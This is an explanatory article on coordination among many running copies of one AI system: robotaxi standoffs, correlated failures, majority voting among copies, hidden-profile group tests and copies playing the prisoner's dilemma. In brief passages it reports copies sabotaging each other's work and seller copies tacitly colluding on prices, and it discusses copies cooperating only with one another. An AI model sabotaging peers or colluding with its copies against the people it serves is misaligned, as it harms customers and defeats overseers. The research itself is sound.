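# Fleet-Level Coordination and Collective Decisions Among Many Copies of One AI

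## What a fleet of copies is and how its members come to act together

Fleet-level coordination is the way many running copies of one AI system come to act together, whether or not anyone designed them to. Such fleets exist because software is cheap to duplicate. A company that has trained one driving system can install it in every car it owns. Hammond, Chan and colleagues observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. This produces thousands of drivers, traders or office assistants that respond to the world by the same rule, a population with no close human parallel.

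A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that turns what an AI observes into what it does. A copy, or instance, is one running deployment of a policy, with its own inputs and history. A fleet is all the copies of one policy in use at the same time, whether they are vehicles, robots or software agents (programs that carry out tasks such as writing code with little supervision). A copy's context is everything it has received or observed so far. For a car, this includes camera images, a map and a route; for an agent built on a language model, it is the agent's instructions and all the text it has read since. The joint action is the combination of what all the copies do at one moment.

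If π is the policy and cᵢ is the context of copy i, then that copy's action is aᵢ = π(cᵢ). The outcome depends on the joint action (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ). All the copies share one π, so their actions can differ only when their contexts do, whereas modeling a crowd of n people would take n different rules.

Copies can still behave differently, most often because their contexts differ, as when one car sees a cyclist and another sees an empty street. Many policies also assign probabilities to actions and draw one at random, so the same context can lead to different actions. Copies may also be running different versions of the software. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, regularly uses software updates to change how its cars drive, as The Wall Street Journal reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). While an update is only partly installed,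 some cars run the old policy and others run a closely related new one, so the fleet is strictly speaking two fleets.

These differences can be smaller than expected. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents built on Claude models. In one of them, 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a computer game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic's researchers expect more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different backgrounds and so different contexts, but they still expect many agents in one situation to behave far more alike than people would.

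### How large the fleets are

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its target for the end of 2026 was 8,000 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The company says little about where the cars are, but Bloomberg estimated that more than 1,200 were in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

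The number of cars per city matters more here than the total, because two copies can only get in each other's way on the same streets. A fleet of 1,200 cars in one city contains about 720,000 pairs. Putting five times as many cars in that city would multiply the number of pairs by about 25, while running 1,200 cars in each of five cities would multiply the number of pairs that share a city by only five.

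The latest published figures for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, measure activity. The service covered 30 cities by October 2026 and drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026).

Software agents are more numerous and much harder to count. China had more than 4.95 million in operation in December 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *AIエージェント495万超が稼働中 AIが自ら仕事をこなす時代に* (2026). In November, Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its agent management service, though a registered agent may be idle most of the time. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) define an agent more strictly, as one continuously running session of a model, which is close to what "copy" means here. They estimate that the computing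 hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of such sessions of the most capable models, but nobody knows how much of that capacity customers will use.

None of these totals is the size of a fleet, because they combine agents that run on many different models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 leading agents, found that documentation was inconsistent across the field. Hammond and colleagues think many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models, because few organisations can afford to train the best ones. If so, the largest fleets may be spread across thousands of firms, each running a few copies of the same model.

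### Three routes, on one narrow road

Suppose two driverless cars from one fleet, A and B, approach each other on a road wide enough for only one. Each can either go or wait in a passing place beside it. If one waits, the other drives through and the waiting car goes a minute later. If both go, they block each other, and if both wait, neither gets through.

The first way copies come to act together is by running the same policy on the same inputs. If the road is perfectly symmetrical, each car sees the mirror image of what the other sees. A policy without randomness then gives both cars the same action, so they both go or both wait. Neither of the two good outcomes can happen, because each requires one car to go while the other waits.

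Choosing at random helps a little. If each car independently goes with probability p, exactly one goes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A visible difference between the cars helps much more, because the same policy can then assign them different roles. Under the rule "the car heading uphill goes first", the cars don't need to communicate, provided that both read the slope the same way.

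Identical behaviour helps when safety requires everyone to do the same thing. Hammond and colleagues tested this with language models that had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Models without special training failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left, and this pair failed in 31 of 40. The models were old and the scenes simple, but the mechanism is general and would apply to a fleet halfway through an update that changed such a convention.

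The second route is messages. In vehicle-to-vehicle communication, or V2V, vehicles tell each other their position, speed and intended manoeuvres directly by radio. Car A transmits that it will wait, B receives this as part of its context, and B goes. Hammond and colleagues describe the general method: if agents want the same thing, one announces its action and the rest fit in with it, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. This requires a leader, but two identical cars may both announce at the same instant that they will wait, which leaves the symmetry between them in place. A tie-break fixed in advance, such as priority for the lower serial number, removes it. Messages also take time, which a car about to collide may not have.

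The third route is a common controller. A dispatcher, human or machine, sees both cars and orders A to wait. Symmetry between the cars causes no problem here, because a single decision determines what both do. The drawback is that the cars depend on the controller and on their link to it. Hammond and colleagues list the usual reasons for leaving decisions with separate agents: parts of the task may have to happen in different places at once, the whole task may be intractably complex for a single agent, and the other agents can carry on if one fails.

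Something close to this example has happened. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a video of two Waymo cars that met on a street with room for one and repeatedly tried to edge past each other. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that three of the company's cars blocked a dead-end street in the same city on 6 December 2025, and that two of them seemed to have touched. An AI expert quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* attributed such standoffs to each car acting independently to stay safe. That explanation fits the first route, but it is an outsider's interpretation, and videos cannot show what the cars computed or transmitted.

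### Common-payoff and mixed-motive games

So far the two cars have had no reason to disagree about who should wait, but they could have one, depending on what the policy counts as success. In game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, these cases differ in their payoffs.

In a common-payoff game all players gain or lose together. Let the fleet's owner score both cars by the total number of minutes their passengers lose, with these invented numbers:

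| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −30 | −1 |
| A waits | −1 | −20 |

Two cells are equally good, and the only difficulty is to land in one of them.

In a mixed-motive game the players' interests overlap without coinciding. Keep the same road and the same minutes, but let each car count only those of its own passengers. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

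| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −15, −15 | 0, −1 |
| A waits | −1, 0 | −10, −10 |

Both cars still want to avoid the standoff and the nose-to-nose meeting, but each would now prefer that the other wait. Messages become less useful because a car can save a minute by convincing the other that it won't stop.

The second game remains different from the first even when both cars run the same policy. Each car in the second table has the goal "get my own passengers there quickly", but their passengers are different. Hammond and colleagues call goals like these symmetric, as when two agents both want a prize only one can win, and reserve "identical" for goals like those of teammates who win or lose together. The distinction may matter little on a real road, where they treat two autonomous vehicles as having nearly identical interests because a collision would harm both far more than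 either could gain by pushing ahead. It matters a good deal when copies of one model work for rival customers.

### Correlation, coordination and collusion

Copies can do the same thing at the same time without responding to one another. Their actions are correlated if they vary together for any reason, including a shared policy. They are coordinated only if the copies adjust to one another, with or without messages. One way to tell the two apart is to force one copy to act differently and see whether the others respond. The actions of the 18 agents with the same branch name were correlated. If the agents had coordinated, they would have avoided the clash.

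Collusion is coordination, at the expense of others, among agents that are meant to act separately. Whether agents are colluding therefore depends on the role people have given them as well as on what they do. Shops that avoid undercutting each other's high prices are colluding because they are supposed to compete, whereas robotaxis that make room for each other are doing what everyone wants. Lawyers and economists usually distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI systems, because their decisions can become linked through a common cause as well as through messages, and because it may be hard to ascribe any intent to them. A policy shared by many copies is one such common cause.

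Their report sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to reach the best result open to them. Conflict, in the report's broad sense, is any outcome among agents with differing objectives that could have been better for one without being worse for another. Collusion is cooperation that people didn't want. A standoff on the narrow road is miscoordination under the first table and conflict under the second, even though it looks the same in both cases.

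Copies of one AI can fall under all three headings. A fleet that works for one owner belongs mainly under miscoordination. Copies with different instructions can come into conflict. When Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program in three different languages, the instances sabotaged each other's work. In another Anthropic experiment, copies that competed as sellers matched prices to the penny, even without a private channel.

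Miscoordination also has different remedies from conflict and collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of agents, treats miscoordination as a technical fault that common standards and better error handling can reduce. It traces conflict and collusion to the agents' incentives, which safety training may not override. That contrast is a little too sharp for copies of one AI, because a developer who controls the policy can change every copy's aims if those aims come from training rather than from each customer's instructions.

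Copies can also fail together without interacting, a typical fleet problem that fits none of the three headings. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that many Waymo cars stopped during a San Francisco power cut. Hammond and colleagues discuss such correlated failures under "network effects", one of the seven risk factors in their report. These factors are conditions that can lead to failures largely regardless of the agents' goals.

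### Why sharing out harm becomes a joint decision

Even when everything goes well on the narrow road, somebody loses a minute. Choosing who loses it is a very mild case of harm allocation, which is the choice, made openly or by default, of who bears a risk or injury that no one can remove.

On an icy road, neither car could stop in time. A could steer into a ditch, at some risk to its one passenger, and leave the road clear for B and its four passengers. Or both could brake and collide at a lower speed. Two human drivers would react separately, each guessing what the other will do, and it would be odd to say they had decided together who got hurt.

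When two cars run copies of one policy, the same software produces both reactions, so its developer can work out what happens when they meet before deploying any cars. If both cars follow a rule such as "always protect your own passengers," the rule determines how the danger is divided between them, even though it seems to concern only one car. It may leave everyone in both cars worse off than some other rule would.

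Messages between the cars add options that neither could safely take alone. Steering A into the ditch helps only if A can count on B to keep straight on. If B swerves too, A's passenger is put at risk needlessly. When the cars can agree on who swerves and share how many people each is carrying, the ditch becomes a real alternative to the collision. A policy that never uses the ditch still allocates the harm by default. Messages also let the cars decide jointly on the road, rather than only through the rule someone chose for both at the design stage, because what A does to its own passenger can depend on who is in B.

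## Why copies fail together and why their votes add little

Copies of one policy can fail at the same moment without affecting one another, as many Waymo cars did in the San Francisco power cut. Testing a single copy shows how often copies fail on average, but not how correlated their failures are, which determines whether they fail one at a time or all at once. In a city full of robotaxis, isolated failures would require a few tow trucks, while simultaneous failures would block streets.

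### How correlation limits the benefit of numbers

Suppose each of n copies has probability p of failing during some period. Let Xᵢ equal 1 if copy i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of Xᵢ, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, is p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two copies. This is 0 if one copy's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails, and 1 if they always fail together. The covariance of Xᵢ and Xⱼ, for two different copies i and j, is then r·p(1 − p).

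The failing share of the fleet is F = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². So

Var(F) = [n·p(1 − p) + n(n − 1)·r·p(1 − p)] / n² = p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r].

As n grows, 1/n approaches zero. If r = 0, the variance also approaches zero, and a large fleet becomes very predictable. If r is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)r, however many copies the owner adds.

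Take p = 1%. This table gives the standard deviation of the failing share (the square root of the variance) in percentage points:

| Copies | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.15 | 4.34 | 9.49 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.28 | 9.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 3.16 | 9.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 3.15 | 9.44 |

Throughout the table, an average of one copy in a hundred fails. In a fleet of 10,000 independent copies, that means about 100 failures per period, and nearly always between 80 and 120. With a correlation of only 0.1, the average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 315. Since the number of failures can't go below zero, most periods must have few failures while a small number have very many.

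The formula also gives the number of independent copies whose average vote would vary as much as that of the n correlated copies. This number is n/[1 + (n − 1)r], which never exceeds 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, which is worth about ten independent members.

However, the correlation depends on what the copies encounter as well as on their shared policy. Two cars in different cities see different traffic, so their ordinary driving errors may be almost uncorrelated, but a faulty update reaches both on the same day. A fleet can have an r near 0 for one kind of failure and near 1 for another, and the failures with low correlation are much easier to observe.

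### Two agents with one model

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured the correlation directly for software agents. They ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit, in which one agent handed its work to a second. They scored the results with ordinary code instead of an AI judge, which could have added correlation.

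In 6,000 of the tasks both agents ran the same small model from the French company Mistral. The first agent failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks. They both failed on 36.3%. The correlation is the excess over independence divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

r = (0.3628 − 0.1465) / √(0.3943 × 0.6057 × 0.3715 × 0.6285) = 0.2163 / 0.2361 ≈ 0.916.

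By the formula above, the two agents were worth 2/1.916, or 1.04 independent ones.

In the remaining tasks the researchers kept the first agent and changed the model behind the second. The last column, worked out from their counts, shows how often the second agent succeeded on tasks the first had failed:

| Second agent runs | Correlation | Odds ratio | Success where the first failed |
|---|---|---|---|
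| The same model | 0.916 | about 780 | 8.0% |
| A smaller model from the same vendor | 0.747 | about 130 | 2.8% |
| Another vendor's model | 0.817 | about 107 | 12.7% |

The apparent advantage of staying with the same vendor is an artefact of measuring by correlation. The smaller model failed half its tasks, and two agents that fail at different rates cannot be perfectly correlated. The odds ratio avoids this problem. It compares the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed with the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded, and it equals 1 under independence. On this measure, using a different model clearly weakened the association, but also switching vendors made no reliable further difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues reported this null result, though they had predicted that switching vendors would help.

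The last column matters most to someone who wants a second agent as a backup. An independent second agent as good as the first would have succeeded on about 61% of the tasks the first one failed. The best of the three succeeded on 12.7%, and the smaller model was a worse backup than another copy, despite its lower correlation.

Part of this could be one agent's failure causing another's, since a bad handoff can spoil the next agent's work. But the researchers also gave the same task to workers that never saw one another's output. Two workers with the same model both failed on 83 to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed, compared with 90% in the handoff. So most of the effect remains when the agents have no contact. Its size may not carry over to other fleets, because these were small models that failed nearly four tasks in ten, and both agents always faced the same task. A fleet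 whose copies work on different tasks should show less correlation.

### Mistakes that different models share

Much larger comparisons also find that models from different companies make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

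This measures whether the models failed in the same way in cases where both failed, so it is different from the r in the formula. It matters for voting because identical wrong answers can beat a right answer that would have won against scattered ones.

Models were more likely to make the same errors if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. Even after accounting for these factors, more accurate models made more similar errors. This may be because the questions good models still miss have a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Whatever the reason, the finding gives little reason to expect the best models to become more varied on their own.

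Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the overlap is justified, since a person who is wrong for the job should rank low everywhere, but an applicant whom the models all misjudge is also rejected everywhere.

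Software engineers ran into shared errors long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make critical software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the program outputs are put to a vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million random tests, six versions never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent.

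Four programmers introduced faults by assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true mathematically but false in borderline cases on a computer that rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Early analysis found that every shared fault occurred at both universities. The students hadn't copied one another, and Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification was to blame. Some parts of a problem may simply be hard, so that people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

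In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still helped, so a backup can be worth having even when its failures are far from independent. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three voting programs failed 131 times, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed.

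### A vote among copies

The hope behind such voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who studied juries in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem for a choice between a right and a wrong option. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability q, greater than one half, then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to choose correctly by majority vote. That likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches q, which is above one half.

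Suppose each voter has a probability q = 60% of being right, independently of the others. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or 64.8%. With 101 voters, the probability is about 98%.

In the simplest model of correlated votes, all copies give one shared answer with probability r and otherwise answer independently. The correlation between any two copies is r, and the majority is right with probability r·q + (1 − r)·M, where q is the chance that a single copy is right and M is the chance that a majority of independent voters is right. With q = 0.6 and r = 0.9, three copies are right 60.5% of the time and 101 copies 63.8%. That is slightly worse than three independent voters, and adding more copies cannot raise the figure above 64%.

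Other models of correlation give different curves. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) points out that pairwise correlations alone don't determine how often the majority of three voters is right. *Odds Law* proves a more general limit, that a very large committee is wrong exactly as often as it meets situations in which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right.

Copies of one policy face this limit because voting removes only one of their two sources of error. A copy can answer wrongly because of an unlucky random draw or because the policy leans towards the wrong answer on that question. The draws are separate, so voting averages them out, but every copy shares the lean. If each copy has a 40% chance of getting a trick question right, a majority vote of 101 copies will be right about 2% of the time. Voting makes the policy's answers more consistent, which helps on most questions but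 hurts on trick ones.

Voting in secret does not make the copies' votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that voters who don't influence one another may still not be independent, since shared evidence, shared concepts or even a hot courtroom can push them all the same way. Copies of one AI start with far more in common than jurors do.

Different models also share some errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. It was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8% and, on two other sets of questions, the best one beat the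 panel. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

An answer counted as "right" here if it agreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors may reflect a shared interpretation of the sentences that differs from most people's.

A committee can still choose how many votes to require, which is useful if wrongly accepting something does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a method for choosing this number, based on the votes of 28 language models. The method allows for the possibility that errors may be more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Raising the threshold reduces wrong acceptances and increases wrong rejections, but it doesn't add any evidence that the voters lack.

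The practical danger is that people will trust a unanimous vote too much. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges who all agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a shared failure looks like corroboration to a human overseer, because several agents checked the work and all agreed.

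### Groups whose members hold different facts

So far the voters have all faced the same question with the same evidence. Copies should be more useful to one another when their contexts differ, because each knows something the others don't. A test called a hidden profile checks whether a group can use such knowledge.

Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ada and Ben. All four have read the same three facts in Ada's favour, and each also knows one fact in Ben's favour that the others don't know. If the facts carry equal weight, every agent sees Ada ahead by three to one, while the group holds four facts for Ben and three for Ada. The group will choose Ben only if all four agents share what they know and take the others' facts into account.

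Anthropic ran 400 discussions of this kind for each of several Claude models. In each, four instances discussed a choice between two options, such as candidates, investments or properties, and then voted. Groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from one coin toss per group. A single instance that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could evidently draw the right conclusion, but most of the groups failed to bring the facts together and act on them.

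People do badly at this too. *Consilience* (2026) traces the test to the psychologists Stasser and Titus in 1985 and cites a meta-analysis in which human groups talked much more about what everyone already knew than about what only one member knew. Copies probably have an extra handicap, because four instances of one policy reading nearly the same file will tend to form the same first impression, with no contrarian to question it.

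Better models may not solve the problem. Li, Naito and Shirado, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), tested 15 models from four families and found that neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted success. Anthropic found that its more intelligent models did perform better, though the only large jump was at the top of the range. It also warned against simply making agents more open to a lone voice, because that openness was the weakness in another of its experiments, where agents had to spot a source that lied to them.

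Copies have one remedy that a human committee lacks, which is to put all their notes into the context of a single instance and let it decide. The near-perfect solo scores were produced this way. It works as long as the notes fit and the copies are allowed to share them, but copies that serve rival customers often won't be.

### One model or several

Teams and fleets of identical copies are easier to repair, test and coordinate than those built from several different models, even if the copies share blind spots. Once engineers have fixed a fault, one update removes it from every copy, which is why a recall of a driverless fleet can consist of a software update. A fleet built from five policies needs a separate investigation for each. What engineers learn from testing one copy also holds for the rest, and all the copies follow the same conventions. In the emergency-vehicle simulations of Hammond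 and colleagues, two models trained on opposite conventions failed far more often than untrained ones.

Correlation can help when a task needs every agent to succeed, because failures concentrated on the same tasks leave more tasks on which all the agents succeed. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' study, both same-model agents succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with the 38% expected if their failures were independent. In hiring, Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because those it favours receive several offers and can choose among them.

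The case for mixing models rests on tasks where only one agent needs to get the answer right. In *EULER* (2026), AI agents looked for solutions to mathematical problems under a fixed budget. On average, a single agent solved 9.6 problems, several copies of one model solved 11.1, and a team that gave proposing, criticising and verifying to different models solved 12.8. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that a mixture of models also beat the same number of copies of the best single model on a formal-logic benchmark.

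Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams of agents that wrote code, screened résumés or reviewed scientific papers over several rounds. The coding teams produced fewer security flaws overall, but certain flaws that all the reviewers tended to miss became more common. In the hiring teams, one deliberately biased agent still influenced the others after the researchers removed it. Neither rerunning the same models with different random seeds nor mixing models from different families noticeably reduced these problems. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) reports that some team designs can have too much diversity, and that combining strong generalist models doesn't necessarily beat the baseline.

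These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider how the group settles on an answer. In mathematics, one correct idea is enough if something can verify it, so a model that is right when its teammates are wrong is valuable even if it is often wrong itself. A group screening résumés has no such check, so it adopts the majority's view even when a lone dissenter is right.

Replacing copies with different models improves a majority vote only if the replacements are accurate enough. Three identical copies that are right 90% of the time give a majority that is right 90% of the time. If two of them are replaced with different models that are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 92.8% of the time, assuming all errors are independent. With replacements that are right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time. Real models' errors are not independent, so the replacements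 would have to be more accurate than this calculation suggests to improve the vote.

Using a different model therefore seems most worthwhile for checking the rest of the fleet's work. Even there, a rule, a measurement or a person may share fewer of the fleet's blind spots than another language model does.

### Why copies that act alike cannot hedge

Variety can also help without anyone being right. When nobody can know what is coming, a population can protect itself by having its members do different things. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this with AI lineages, which are families of copies that share a policy and grow or shrink from one round of deployment to the next. In each round, the whole lineage faces either normal conditions or a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure.

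An example with invented numbers shows how the hedge works. Suppose nine rounds in ten are normal and the rest bring a shock. A bold copy leaves two successors in a normal round and none after a shock, while a cautious copy always leaves one. An all-bold lineage dies at the first shock, and an all-cautious one never grows. Now suppose each copy chooses for itself, with a 20% chance of being cautious. The lineage grows by a factor of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 in a normal round, and a shock cuts it to 0.2 of its size. Because growth compounds, the long-run growth factor is the geometric mean, 1.8⁰·⁹ × 0.2⁰·¹, or about 1.44 a round. With these numbers, a 20% share of cautious copies gives the fastest long-run growth.

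If all copies instead make the same choice in each round, even a random one, the lineage will sometimes be entirely bold, and a shock will eventually arrive in one of those rounds and wipe it out. The only safe course is permanent caution, which means no growth. Lo and Zhao prove more generally that the long-run growth rate can peak at a mixture of the two strategies when copies choose independently, but changes linearly with the mixture when they all choose alike. In that case, one of the pure strategies is always at least as good as any mixture.

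Lo and Zhao asked when natural selection would favour AI that helps people. In their model, people prefer to restore helpful systems after a shock, so being somewhat helpful insures a lineage against shocks. If all the copies in a lineage act as one, the lineage will be either entirely helpful or entirely self-serving, except when the two strategies happen to grow equally fast. This is theory, and Lo and Zhao say they have no record of shared failures from which to estimate how often shocks occur.

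Copies of one policy can hedge in this way, because separate random draws are enough to make them act differently in the same situation. But the draws don't add knowledge, so if the policy can't recognise a hazard, none of its copies will.

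## Copies that cannot talk: acting alike and dividing a task

Whether copies of one policy should act alike or differently depends on the task. If each copy could gain a little by cheating the others, but everyone would lose if all cheated, they should all make the same choice. If two cars meet on a road with room for one, they have to make different choices. Copies that can't communicate have an advantage when a task calls for the same choice and a handicap when it calls for different ones.

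### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The standard model of mutual temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs, in dollars, that Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, used, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does: $5 instead of $3 if B cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get $1, although they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

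Hofstadter thought that perfect reasoners would do better. If reasoning alone settles what to do, both players must reach the same conclusion, just as two pupils who divide 507 by 13 must both get 39. This rules out the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects, so each player only has to compare $3 for mutual cooperation with $1 for mutual defection. Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrational. It didn't come naturally to the twenty friends he asked to play a version of the game. Of the first seven whose answers he describes, five defected, and one of the two cooperators had decided by tossing a coin. "What I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does," one defector explained.

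Two copies of a deterministic policy with identical inputs will choose alike, even if they reason badly. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives either copy a reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) compared the dilemma to Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take a visible thousand dollars and also receives a million if a reliable predictor foresaw that the player would leave the thousand. The player's choice is evidence about whether the million will come but does not affect it. In the same way, a player's choice in the dilemma is evidence about what a replica will do.

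Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, which here means cooperating with the replica. Lewis defended causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about. The player's choice does not affect the replica's, and the player does better by defecting whether the replica cooperates or defects. Lewis therefore favoured defecting even when the players are certain they will decide alike.

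The two theories can disagree even when the players are far from perfect copies. Let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. On the evidential view, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. In Lewis's version, where a thousand dollars is set against a million, s only has to be above 50.05%. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) also defends defecting, but it assumes that neither player knows much about how the other decides, which isn't true of copies that know they are copies.

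### Choosing a policy for the whole fleet

When a developer installs one policy in a whole fleet, that choice causes what both copies do, unlike the choice of a player inside the game. If copies meet only each other, a cooperating policy earns each of them $3 and a defecting policy earns each $1, so even a causal decision theorist should install the cooperating policy.

The philosophical dispute still matters if a copy works out for itself what to do, as agents built on language models often do. A copy that reasons as Lewis did will defect, so a developer who wants such agents to cooperate can't rely on their being copies and has to train or instruct them to cooperate.

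The better policy depends on how often a copy meets outsiders. Suppose a share m of a copy's encounters are with other copies, and it cannot tell which ones. If outsiders always defect, always cooperating earns an average of 3m per encounter and always defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if more than a third of encounters are with copies. If outsiders always cooperate, defecting earns 5 − 4m and cooperating earns 3, so the threshold rises to one half. A copy that can recognise other copies can do better by cooperating only with them, but this is collusion if the copies are supposed to compete.

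*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. If each player assumes that all the others will switch strategy whenever it does, the only stable outcomes are the best ones available to players who all use the same strategy.

When players are similar but not identical, the guarantee weakens quickly as their number grows. If each of n players assumes that any other player will follow its switch with probability b, their payoff can fall short of that best outcome by up to 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range between the highest and lowest payoffs. With b = 0.99, this limit is 1% for two players and 63% for a hundred. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies are rare in practice, because they would need the same model, compressed in the same way, with the same surrounding software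 and instructions.

### How language models treat their copies

Kundu and colleagues also told nine language models how similar the other player in a one-round dilemma was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Without this information, every model but one defected nearly every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even against a player described as 100% similar, and some of its written reasoning resembled Lewis's argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, so their cooperation may depend more on what someone tells them than on how alike the players are.

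In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves. In prisoner's dilemmas, most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 on a scale where 0 means both players defect and 1 means both cooperate. So knowing about the copy helped, but far less than Hofstadter's argument suggests.

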